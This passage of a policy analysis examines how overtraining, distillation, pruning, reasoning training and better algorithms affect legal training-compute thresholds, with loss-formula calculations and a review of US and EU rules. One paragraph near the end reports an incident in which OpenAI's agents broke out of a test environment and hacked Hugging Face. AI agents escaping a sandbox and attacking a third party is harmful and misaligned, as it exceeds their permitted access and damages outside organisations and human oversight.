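To find the cause, the team trained much smaller models and added random noise to their parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pre-training. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters, and the team concluded that the longer a model is pre-trained, the more fine-tuning disrupts what it has already learned. At first, the gains from additional pre-training outweigh this growing fragility, but eventually they no longer do. The team calls the result catastrophic overtraining, although the loss was only 2 or 3 points.

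The effect did not appear in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per parameter. The copy of OLMo-1B that did worse was trained on 3,000 tokens per parameter. Llama 3 8B falls between the two, so these experiments don't settle whether it is affected.

Later work suggests that developers can reduce the damage. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models with a billion parameters each at different learning rates, which control how much the parameters change at each step. Among models that learned the new material equally well, those fine-tuned at lower rates forgot less of their earlier training. They attribute the fragility to the common practice of gradually reducing the learning rate during pre-training, which leaves the model in a state where small changes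 to its parameters raise the loss sharply. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that models respond better to fine-tuning when pre-trained with stronger weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small. The model with the lowest loss after pre-training was not always the best one after fine-tuning, so a developer who plans to fine-tune an overtrained model may do better to accept a slightly higher pre-training loss.

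## Does overtraining take a model below the threshold?

People who doubt compute thresholds often point to overtraining. They argue that developers overtrain small models because small models are cheap to run, and that some of these models are very capable but are trained with too little compute to reach a threshold.

Training Llama 3 8B took only about 7 percent of the European threshold and less than 1 percent of the American one. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a newsletter essay, points out that 18 months after the launch of GPT-4, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks, although GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion. But a small model from 2024 and a large one from 2023 differ in their training text and methods as well as in their ratio of tokens to parameters. The comparison therefore shows that capable models can fall below a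 threshold, but not that overtraining is the reason.

The weak step in the argument that overtraining takes a model below the threshold is the claim that overtrained small models use little compute. Llama 3 8B used little compared with the largest models of its time, but about 5.5 times as much as a compute-optimal model with the same predicted loss would need. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing models after training, cites a list by Pistillo and Villalobos of four ways to build a frontier-level model below a compute threshold, which does not include overtraining. The four ways are fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using extra compute at inference.

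### Equal capability takes more compute

If a compute-optimal model and a smaller, overtrained model have the same architecture, the same kind of training text and the same loss, the overtrained model must have taken more compute to train. If it had taken less, its developer could have used the difference in compute to train it further and reach a lower loss than the first model for the same total, so the first model would not have been compute-optimal.

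The loss formula shows how much more. At the compute-optimal point, the two exponents alone determine how the avoidable part of the loss divides between limited size and limited text. With the exponents that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, 51.3 percent comes from size and 48.7 percent from text. If a developer trains a model with a fraction s of the optimal parameters on t times the optimal amount of text, the loss stays the same when

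0.513 × s^(−0.348) + 0.487 × t^(−0.366) = 1

and training compute changes by a factor of s × t. The formula's other constants cancel out, including the very uncertain B. The multiples below are original calculations from this equation, not results that Besiroglu's team published.

At half the optimal size, the first term rises from 0.513 to 0.652. The second must then fall to 0.348, which takes 2.5 times as much text and raises training compute by a factor of about 1.3. A model a third of the optimal size needs 6.3 times the text and 2.1 times the compute, and a model a quarter of the optimal size needs 18 times the text and 4.5 times the compute. (Educating Silicon gives 4.62 for a quarter because it used rounded exponents.) Below about a seventh of the optimal size, the first term alone exceeds 1, so no amount of text is enough.

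Suppose a compute-optimal model takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the European threshold. A developer who builds an equally capable model at a third of the size needs about 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the threshold, so overtraining makes the model subject to the law. A developer who wanted the strongest possible model just below the threshold would avoid overtraining, because a compute-optimal model achieves the lowest loss with the permitted compute. Heim and Koessler had this situation in mind when they described compute as hard to game. If nothing else changed, the trend towards heavier overtraining would make a fixed threshold stricter each year, since it would cover weaker and weaker models.

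Llama 3 70B is a real example of the effect. Its training took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 63 percent of the European threshold. By the corrected formula, a compute-optimal model with the same loss would have about 186 billion parameters and take 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 37 percent of the threshold. Educating Silicon estimated that the equivalent model would have 260 billion parameters and that overtraining increased compute by a factor of three, but it compared Llama's tokens per parameter with a column of its table that lists total tokens.

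The formula also implies a limit to how much overtraining can improve a very small model. Even with unlimited text, a dense model with 8 billion parameters would only match a compute-optimal model with about 55 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens. Training that larger model takes 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, about 3 percent of the European threshold. If models with 8 billion parameters have caught up with GPT-4, most of the gain must come from better text, better algorithms or distillation.

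### How certain the multiples are

The direction of the effect follows from the definition of compute-optimal, but its size depends on the exponents, and published estimates of them differ. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), for example, includes a fit to 217 of the DeepMind runs that gives a larger exponent for text. The same calculation with other exponents gives these multiples of training compute.

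| Source of the exponents | Half the optimal size | A third | A quarter | Size below which no amount of text is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.3 | 2.1 | 4.5 | 15% |
| DeepMind's original fit, unrounded | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 10% |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 1.3 | 2.7 | 10 | 20% |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer data | 1.3 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 15% |
| Videau and colleagues, their own runs | 1.9 | impossible | impossible | 35% |
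| Sardana and colleagues, all runs | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 4% |

The calculation also works for Videau's formula, which raises the sum of the size and text terms to a power. The power makes no difference because two models have the same loss only if their sums are equal.

A half-size model needs between 10 and 90 percent more compute on every set of exponents. For a quarter-size model, the estimates range from 1.8 times the compute to impossible. The half-size model is trained on about 100 tokens per parameter and the quarter-size model on about 1,400. According to Kricheli and colleagues, DeepMind's runs covered 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter, so the quarter-size figures in the first three rows extrapolate well beyond the data. In Besiroglu's fit, moving both exponents by one standard error changes the quarter-size multiple to 3.7 or 5.6.

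Sardana's team trained models at very high ratios of tokens to parameters. Because loss kept falling, they found no evidence for de Vries's critical model size. That doesn't settle the question, since the standard formula also predicts that loss keeps falling, though never below the part due to the model's limited size. Their more useful result here is that, at ratios from 20 to 500, loss fell with compute along nearly parallel lines. This suggests that the penalty for a given degree of overtraining stays roughly the same as models grow.

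Average loss may also hide limits on particular abilities. Ruiloba Portilla cites Huang and colleagues, who found that models below a critical size can't learn rare, complex tasks even with unlimited data, because common tasks use up their capacity. If that holds for large models, an overtrained model could match a bigger one on average but be worse at the specialised skills that concern regulators.

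Absolute figures, such as the size of the compute-optimal model at the European threshold, are less certain than the multiples. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched four sets of training runs for fits that matched the data at least as well as the one from the usual method. When they extrapolated these fits to 300 times the largest run's compute, the estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. The fit in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* has to be extrapolated even further to reach the European threshold, because its runs all used less than 10^21 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of that threshold.

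### When a model gets many attempts

The equal-capability argument judges a model by its loss, which measures how well it predicts text in a single pass. It doesn't cover repeated sampling, where Roberts and colleagues found that overtrained models beat compute-optimal ones with the same training and inference budgets. In their forecasts, models of Chinchilla proportions don't improve steadily with training compute, because larger models get fewer attempts for the same inference budget.

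Here overtraining does get more out of a given number of FLOP, and an overtrained model below a threshold could outperform a compute-optimal one somewhat above it. The advantage matters most where a computer can check the answer, for example by testing whether software breaks into a test machine. The compute used to generate the model's attempts does not count towards any legal threshold. *Beyond Training* reviews the existing rules and finds that none imposes a duty on inference.

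The same paper suggests that repeated sampling, longer reasoning or running several models together could cut the training compute needed for a capability from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP. Ruiloba Portilla's data point to a smaller effect. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best models in one band of training compute needed about 111,000 inference tokens to score 70 percent. The best models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. At that rate, cutting training compute a hundredfold would take about 200 times as many tokens. In every period he examined, scores also stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens.

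Repeated attempts can make up for some missing training compute, but they do so less well on harder tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model took nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from each additional token as the smaller model did. On tau2-bench, an easier test, the smaller model gained more.

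### Equal counts, unequal sizes

A model's training FLOP count depends on the product of its parameters and training tokens, so models of different sizes can have the same count. By the corrected formula, a compute-optimal model at the European threshold has about 310 billion parameters. A developer could reach the same total by training a 42-billion-parameter model on 40 trillion tokens. The smaller model would be somewhat weaker, with a predicted loss of 1.937 compared with 1.912. A compute-optimal model could match that loss with only 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

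The smaller model costs less than a seventh as much to run, though. At two bytes per parameter, a copy takes up 84 gigabytes instead of 620. The threshold applies equally to both models, although many more people could afford to run the smaller one if its parameters leaked or the developer published them. This part of the objection to compute thresholds still holds. A count of training compute still reflects an overtrained model's capability, but it doesn't measure how cheaply other people could run the model.

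### A minimum size for regulated models

A limited supply of useful text would also turn the threshold into a minimum model size. Since C = 6ND, a model trained on D tokens reaches a threshold C only if it has at least C/(6D) active parameters. If developers can't find more than D tokens of useful text, the law exempts every model below that size, regardless of what it can do.

The next table shows this minimum, calculated for different amounts of text. The examples below assume 40 trillion tokens, a figure chosen to be somewhat above the 28 trillion that Liquid AI used for LFM2.5-350M. If developers can find twice as much text, the minimum size halves.

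| Training tokens | Minimum active parameters at 10^25 FLOP | Minimum active parameters at 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion (Llama 3) | 111 billion | 1.1 trillion |
| 28 trillion (LFM2.5-350M) | 60 billion | 595 billion |
| 40 trillion | 42 billion | 417 billion |
| 100 trillion | 17 billion | 167 billion |
| 208 trillion | 8 billion | 80 billion |

A dense model with 8 billion parameters would need about 208 trillion training tokens to reach even the European threshold, nearly 14 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3. It would need more than 2,000 trillion to reach the American one. Overtraining alone is unlikely to make such a model dangerous, because more text can improve it only so much. But if some other method made it dangerous, neither threshold would cover it. Four common practices affect how reliable these minimums are.

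The minimum size is not a physical limit, because a developer can train a model on the same text more than once. The laws count operations, and a second pass over the text takes as many as the first. With 40 trillion distinct tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model would reach 10^25 FLOP after a little over five passes. A model that small should tolerate the repetition fairly well, because it is less prone to overfitting.

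However, developers have little reason to repeat text to go below the minimum size. Even if repeated tokens were as useful as new ones, raising Llama 3 8B to 10^25 FLOP would take 14 times the training compute and reduce its predicted loss only from 2.022 to 2.003. A compute-optimal model trained with the same compute would have a loss of 1.912. But *Practical Scaling Laws* finds that the best plan shifts towards smaller datasets and more passes as text becomes more expensive, so developers will probably repeat text more in future. A few passes would noticeably lower the minimum size for models of 20 or 30 billion parameters, which benefit more from the extra training.

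Synthetic text, which is written by another model, adds to the supply of training text and so lowers the minimum. The reduction can be much larger in Europe, where the compute used to generate the text also counts. If a generator with 200 billion parameters, roughly Erdil's estimate for GPT-4o, writes all the training text for an 8-billion-parameter model, each token takes 4 × 10^11 FLOP to write and 4.8 × 10^10 to train on. The small model then reaches the European threshold after about 22 trillion tokens, instead of the 208 trillion it would need if only its own training compute counted. If the American definitions exclude the compute used to generate text, the number of tokens needed to reach the American thresholds does not change.

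So far, generating synthetic text has usually taken a smaller share of the total compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that using GPT-4o to write synthetic text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25 percent as much compute as pre-training the model, and calls this a relatively extreme case. At that ratio, the European minimum falls from 42 billion parameters to 33 billion.

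In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own training data by attempting problems, so this stage can add compute without adding collected text. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, according to Epoch AI, this stage used a fifth as much compute as pre-training. That ratio would lower the minimum model size at the European threshold to 35 billion parameters. If the two stages used equal compute, the minimum would be 21 billion. An 8-billion-parameter model pre-trained on 40 trillion tokens would need more than four times its pre-training compute in reinforcement learning to cross the threshold. Such ratios are conceivable, since Epoch AI expected reinforcement learning to become the larger part of training at the frontier.

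Reinforcement learning can increase a model's capability much faster than its training compute. During reinforcement learning, R1-Zero's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 percent. A small model may well become dangerous this way long before it reaches a compute threshold.

For sparse models, the minimum applies only to active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has about 670 billion parameters in total but only 37 billion active ones, and Kimi K2 has 32 billion active ones. Neither would have reached the European threshold in pre-training even with 40 trillion tokens. Some very large models can therefore stay below the threshold without any unusual effort by their developers. gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion for each token, so its pre-training would have to cover about 330 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. That is more than the dense 8-billion-parameter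 model would need, although gpt-oss-120b is almost 15 times as large.

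## Distillation and better algorithms

Overtraining increases the training compute needed for a given capability, so it can't explain how small models have caught up with much larger ones from a few years earlier. Other methods reduce the compute needed. A developer can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, shrink an existing model, add a fairly short stage of reasoning training, or find a better training method.

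Developers often combine these methods with overtraining in a single model, which makes them easy to confuse.

| Method | Training compute for a given capability | Related compute outside the model's own training run |
|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | Higher | None |
| Distillation | Lower | Training and running the teacher |
| Synthetic text | Usually lower | Generating and filtering the text |
| Pruning | Lower | Training the original model |
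| Reasoning training | Lower, for tasks that need reasoning | Training and running reward models |
| Better algorithms | Lower | Experiments that led to the new method |

### How a student learns from a teacher

Ordinary pre-training treats the token that came next in the text as the only right answer. If a sentence begins "She poured the tea into a" and continues with "cup", training makes "cup" more likely and every other word less likely, including "mug". In distillation, the developer also runs a stronger model, the teacher, over the text to get a probability for every possible next token, perhaps 60 percent for "cup" and 20 percent for "mug". The developer then trains the smaller student model to match these probabilities.

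Let q(v) be the student's probability for token v. Ordinary training minimises −log q(x), where x is the token that came next. Distillation minimises

−Σ p(v) log q(v)

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for v and the sum covers every token. Ordinary training is the special case in which p is 1 for the actual next token and 0 for all the others.

The teacher's probabilities contain more information than the text alone. If "mug" follows in 20 percent of such sentences, a model that learned only from the text would need about 400 of them to estimate that figure with a standard error of 2 percentage points, whereas a good teacher provides an estimate from the first sentence. The real saving is smaller, because models also learn from related sentences, and a student copies its teacher's mistakes.

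Distillation doesn't remove the limits of a small model. Under the corrected loss formula, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens of ordinary text has an avoidable loss of 0.173 due to its size and 0.047 due to its limited text. If a teacher only made each token more informative, it could remove at most 0.047. Larger gains in particular skills probably depend on the subject matter of the training text. For instance, a teacher can write millions of worked solutions to programming problems, and a student trained on them will use more of its capacity for programming, though its average loss on general text may hardly change.

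Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind discussed distillation in their 2025 analysis of compute that the laws don't account for. One of their examples is DistilBERT, which was distilled from BERT, an early Google language model. DistilBERT had 40 percent fewer parameters than BERT and kept 97 percent of its capabilities, but took only 3 percent as much compute to train. The loss formula implies that overtraining a model at 60 percent of the compute-optimal size takes about 12 percent more compute than training the compute-optimal model. The comparison is loose, because BERT was a different kind of model and DistilBERT was slightly weaker than BERT, but distillation clearly lowers the compute count while overtraining raises it.

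The practice has since become common among the largest developers, who use it for the same reason they overtrain models. Meta, for example, distilled the small and medium-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

### Synthetic text and pruning

A developer who uses another company's model through a paid service often can't see its full probabilities, only the text it writes. Training on that text is still distillation in the broad sense, but Epoch AI classes it as synthetic data and uses "distillation" only for training on the probabilities. Synthetic text gives the student less information per token, but the developer can choose its subject and difficulty.

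Models can also help prepare training material by rating the quality of collected text, discarding the worst of it, or expanding a bare mathematics problem into a series of reasoning steps. Kimi K2's developers used models to generate practice environments for the later stages of training, including tools, tasks and marking schemes. These methods can make training more effective without adding operations to the training run itself.

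A developer can also overtrain a model on synthetic text. The extra tokens raise the training compute counted toward a threshold, while the better text lowers the compute needed to reach a given capability.

To prune a finished model, a developer removes the parameters that contribute least, often whole layers, and trains the rest for a while to recover lost performance. The smaller model keeps much of what the original had learned. The Center for Data Innovation lists pruning, distillation, quantisation and sparse upcycling as ways to derive a capable model without a large training run. Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory but has the same number of parameters. Sparse upcycling turns a dense model into a mixture of experts by copying parts of it and continuing the training. The Center describes all four methods as producing smaller models, but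 upcycling increases the total number of parameters.

Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters took 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and a developer prunes it to 200 billion parameters and repairs it with 500 billion tokens of text. The repair takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 6 percent of the European threshold. The pruned model exceeds the threshold only if the law also counts the original training compute, which would bring the total to nearly twice the threshold.

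### The compute behind a distilled student

The same question arises for a student model, where the amounts of compute are larger. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 400 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens, then uses it to train a student with 8 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens. The teacher processes each of the student's training tokens once, using 2 FLOP per parameter.

| Step | FLOP | Running total | Total as a share of the European line |
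|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student (6 × 8 billion × 5 trillion) | 2.4 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^23 | 2% |
| Running the teacher (2 × 400 billion × 5 trillion) | 4.0 × 10^24 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 42% |
| Training the teacher (6 × 400 billion × 8 trillion) | 1.9 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^25 | 234% |

Only the last item takes the total over the European threshold. Even the full total is less than a quarter of the American threshold.

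The student is trained on 625 tokens per parameter, about 30 times the Chinchilla ratio, so it is overtrained as well as distilled. The first row includes all of its overtraining. The second and third rows, which are due to distillation, account for 99 percent of the total.

Running the teacher takes nearly 17 times as much compute as training the student. For the same 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, the developer could have trained the student on 88 trillion tokens of ordinary text, if that much useful text were available. Distillation is therefore partly a way to use compute to improve training material when text is scarce. It takes much less compute per student if the developer saves the teacher's outputs and trains several students on them. A developer can also train teacher and student together, as Meta did with one of its Llama 4 models, and reuse the predictions the teacher makes during its own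 training.

If the teacher writes the text instead of reading it, the figure in the second row stays roughly the same for each token the student uses. But developers discard much of what their models write. If this developer kept less than about 41 percent of it, the compute used to generate the text would take the total over the European threshold even without the teacher's training, provided that compute used on discarded text counts.

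### What each law counts

Executive Order 14110 counted the compute used for pre-training and later training of the model itself. According to Epoch AI, it left out the compute used to generate synthetic data, so only the first row would have counted. The same is probably true of the American state laws, which don't mention synthetic data. Under this rule, the student would be at about a quarter of 1 percent of the American threshold.

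The European total is at least 17 times larger if the teacher wrote the text, because Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation. The recital doesn't list using a teacher only to supply probabilities for existing text, but it covers activities meant to improve the model before release, and this seems to be one. Whether the teacher's own training counts is less clear, because the recital's examples don't include it and the developer may have built the teacher as a separate product. According to Epoch AI, policies typically count only the student's training run.

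In the American states, at least, pruning looks like a material modification of an existing model, so the compute from the original run should count toward the pruned model's total. A distilled student usually starts from random parameters, and its count starts from zero. Two models of the same size and ability, both derived from the same large model, can therefore have very different training compute totals under the law.

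There is a good case for counting the teacher's training, since the teacher largely determines what the student can learn, but the rule would cover every student of a large teacher, however weak. A student with 100 million parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens, takes only 6 × 10^18 FLOP to train. Adding the compute for the teacher above would bring its total to 1.9 × 10^25, and the law would presume that a model small enough for a cheap phone poses systemic risk. A few such mistakes wouldn't matter much in a first filter, but developers can make thousands of small students from one teacher.

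The developer of a student may not know the figures either. A company that buys text from a competitor's model usually doesn't know how many parameters the model has, so it can't calculate even the second row accurately, and it is even less likely to know the third. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the arrangements in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom, and found that they rely on figures that developers report themselves. None has an independent technical means of checking that a developer hasn't used distillation or fine-tuning to stay below a threshold. Cloud companies' billing records would help regulators check a large training run, but would be much less useful for distillation, because the student's run is small and the teacher may run in another company's data centre.

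### New York's deleted clause

New York is the only state that tried to address distillation directly. The original RAISE Act covered distilled models, Center for Data Innovation reports, so a student model could have fallen under the law because of the model it learned from, even if its own training used little compute. The March 2026 amendments deleted this clause before the Act could take effect, so it never applied to any model.

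Removing the distillation clause made the state laws more consistent and spared developers some difficult questions. The internet now contains a lot of AI-written text, so almost any new language model learns something from the outputs of stronger ones. A distillation clause therefore needs to specify how much of this learning is enough to trigger it, and whether the developer's intent matters. A developer that distils its own large model knows it has done so, but an outside regulator might struggle to prove it.

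The deletion still leaves a gap, because none of the three state laws now has a provision for small models with powerful teachers. The original clause might not have covered the student in the worked example either. If such a clause covers only students of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, it excludes any student of a teacher trained with 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Reasoning training

Reasoning training teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers, mostly by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The compute for this stage counts towards the legal total, unlike the compute used to train a teacher model. But each operation can improve the model far more than an operation in pre-training does, as with R1-Zero.

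Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that was probably based on it. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that the same amount of further pre-training would have produced almost no improvement. Some of the improvement came from letting o1-high think for longer on each question, which uses compute after training.

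In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published similar evidence in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies agree on limits based partly on pre-training loss. Kaplan points out that this loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A summary of the article, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of general capability. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (about 0.876 compared with 0.902) but scored 137, while o3 scored 149.

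These results limit what the loss formula can show, because two models with the same loss can differ greatly in ability if one has had more or better reasoning training. A fair comparison between an overtrained model and a compute-optimal one therefore requires the same later training for both.

According to oaoage's summary, Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss could push developers towards reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. A compute threshold creates a milder version of this incentive. Every operation counts equally towards the threshold, so a developer just below it does best to use its remaining operations where they add the most capability.

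In 2025, Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. Growth that fast can't last once reasoning training takes up a large part of a developer's budget. If reasoning training starts at 10 percent of pre-training compute, one tenfold increase makes the two roughly equal, and reasoning training then adds substantially to the total counted toward a legal threshold.

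Even then, the total leaves out some of the work. Many developers train separate reward models, which score the main model's answers during reinforcement learning. A developer may generate millions of answers to train one reward model. Epoch AI says current frameworks leave this compute out, although OpenAI researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their system's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Software around the finished model also adds capability without any training. Claude Code, for example, gives Anthropic's models tools for working on a programmer's files.

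### Better algorithms

Unlike distillation and pruning, algorithmic progress doesn't depend on an existing strong model. Researchers find a better architecture, a more stable way to adjust the parameters or a better mixture of training text, and the next model reaches a given level of performance with fewer operations. In the loss formula, overtraining changes only N and D, while a better algorithm changes the constants, which usually reduces the avoidable loss for every combination of N and D.

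Suppose these improvements reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year. A capability that took C FLOP at the start takes C/g^t after t years. If g is 2, a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, when the American threshold was set, needs 1.25 × 10^25 three years later. If g is 3, it needs 3.7 × 10^24. A yearly factor of about 2.15 would bring it down to the European threshold in three years. These rates are illustrative. The true rate differs between skills and between companies, and it is hard to separate from the effects of better data and distillation, so effective compute is hard to estimate.

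Epoch AI notes that regulators could deal with progress in pre-training by updating the threshold from time to time. This works badly for distillation, because distillation lowers the compute used to train some models and not others. To cover the student in the worked example, a regulator would have to lower the European threshold to less than a fortieth of its present level. The lower threshold would also cover Llama 3 8B and many other models that are years behind the frontier.

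Any regulator who lowers a threshold also has to account for rising spending, which pushes more models over a fixed threshold. The Center for Data Innovation cites a projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Ansari mentions a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP. That would exempt many harmless models from the law's duties, but it would also exempt efficient models that are just as capable as those above the new threshold.

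### Anthropic's disclosure

Developers usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have had to estimate how far the best models are from the thresholds. But on 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). He said that some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and that some had taken considerably less compute than 10^26 FLOP. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

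This is the best evidence so far that the American threshold misses frontier models, because it comes from a company that trains them. Overtraining can't explain why these models fall below the threshold, since it would have increased their training compute.

McCandlish didn't name the models or give a figure for each. "Most" leaves room for exceptions, which could be the strongest models. In a LessWrong discussion started by backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov argued that the statement is consistent with totals above 10^26 for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, and guessed that several versions of the mid-sized Opus were below that. If even one of its models exceeded the threshold, Anthropic would remain a frontier developer under SB 53, though its other models would still be outside the definition.

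backslashN reports that McCandlish later said the figure included all training after pre-training, which would mean that leaving out reinforcement learning doesn't explain how models with such low totals can be so capable. McCandlish's reported remarks don't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of distillation, and Nesov suspects that Anthropic trained one version of Opus partly on the outputs of a larger model. If so, the compute used to train the larger model helped keep that version's total low.

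The total also depends on the number format. Chips perform more operations per second on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones, but the American definitions count every operation once, whatever the format. Nesov had earlier estimated 3 × 10^26 operations for an Opus model, assuming Anthropic used 8-bit numbers. After the disclosure, he thought 16-bit numbers more likely, which would mean fewer operations in the same time on the same chips.

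Finally, the statement concerns only one company. McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their data. If that is right, other developers need more compute for similar models, and the threshold is a better fit for those models. Anthropic had a commercial reason to present itself as efficient, but McCandlish acknowledged that the disclosure would help competitors. He used it to support a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which he expected to affect Anthropic more than most companies.

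McCandlish illustrated the gap with a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. He said that reliance on the 10^26 threshold had left the incident outside regulation. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports the state's position that the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, and GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* repeats this. Neither identifies that threshold as the compute threshold. SB 53 requires reports only of critical incidents, so officials may have meant that the harm was not serious enough. GovAI also notes that OpenAI notified the European authorities.

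Forum user backslashN called the disclosure very bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, because a secret project might need less hardware than the agreements' designers assumed. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. In his example, if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, a model of that level still takes 10^26 FLOP. His figures are guesses, but the reply is sound for a gain of that size, which would weaken a compute threshold without making it useless.

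McCandlish expects faster progress as AI systems take over more of the research on algorithms. An independent monitoring group found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). That finding is about overall development speed and doesn't show how much compute each model needs.

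### California's review

California published recommendations for its AI safety laws just over two weeks before McCandlish's statement. The Government Operations Agency prepared the report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with the state's emergency services office and four outside experts. The governor's official summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), doesn't mention the 10^26 threshold or propose a new number.

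Even so, some of the recommendations would make the threshold less important. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and release. It would also expand incident reporting and gain the power to order a model shut down in an emergency. These rules would cover both distilled students and efficient frontier models if the Legislature applied them without a compute test, but would cover neither if it tied them to SB 53's existing definition of a frontier model.

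The Legislature will have another chance to consider the threshold when the Department of Technology makes its first yearly recommendation, due by 1 January 2027, less than a month after Anthropic's disclosure. The department has been instructed to keep the definition focused on the frontier, which now supports a lower threshold because some frontier models are trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

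### Four example models

Four hypothetical models make it easier to compare the thresholds with other rules.

| Example | Parameters | Training tokens | Own training compute | European line | American line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large compute-optimal model | 400 billion | 8 trillion | 1.9 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| Overtrained model | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | Below | Below |
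| Distilled student | 8 billion | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10^23 | Below | Below |
| Efficient frontier model | Not specified | Not specified | 5 × 10^25 | Above | Below |

The large compute-optimal model is the teacher from the worked example, with 20 tokens per parameter. The overtrained model has the proportions of Llama 3 8B and was trained on ordinary text without a teacher. The distilled student is the same size as the overtrained model and takes the same compute to run. If it were also trained on ordinary text without a teacher, its predicted loss would be 2.04, slightly worse than the overtrained model's 2.02, so any advantage it has comes from its teacher. Including the compute the teacher uses on the student's training text raises the student's total to 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still below the European threshold.

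The efficient frontier model represents the kind of model McCandlish described. Its developer used better algorithms to match competitors' models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, which requires at least a twofold gain in efficiency. It is the only one of the four models at the frontier, and the American threshold excludes all four.

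## How capable small models are in dangerous domains

A model below a compute threshold is a problem for the law only if it can do serious harm. High scores on general tests are weak evidence that it can, because a model can answer science questions well and still be of little use in a cyberattack. Even a model that does help an attacker may add little to what the attacker could get from a search engine or another model.

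Most published tests of dangerous abilities cover the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, and those models are not small. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 40 times as many as fit on a consumer graphics card. But it is a sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Even with 40 trillion training tokens, it would have to use more than a quarter of them for each token to reach the American threshold in pre-training, and DeepSeek-V3 uses only about one in 18. V4-Pro is therefore very probably below that threshold. Tests of such models are relevant to the thresholds for this reason, though they are poor evidence about small models.

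### Scores on general tests

Small models have beaten much larger ones on general tests for years, and Hooker cited such results in her 2024 critique of compute thresholds. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer from Cohere, the AI company where she led a research lab, repeats several of her examples. Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters, and Cohere's Aya 23 8B outperformed the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters consistently matched or beat larger ones on a public leaderboard of open models. Cohere concludes that more and more models well below a threshold may be more capable than models above it, yet face less oversight.

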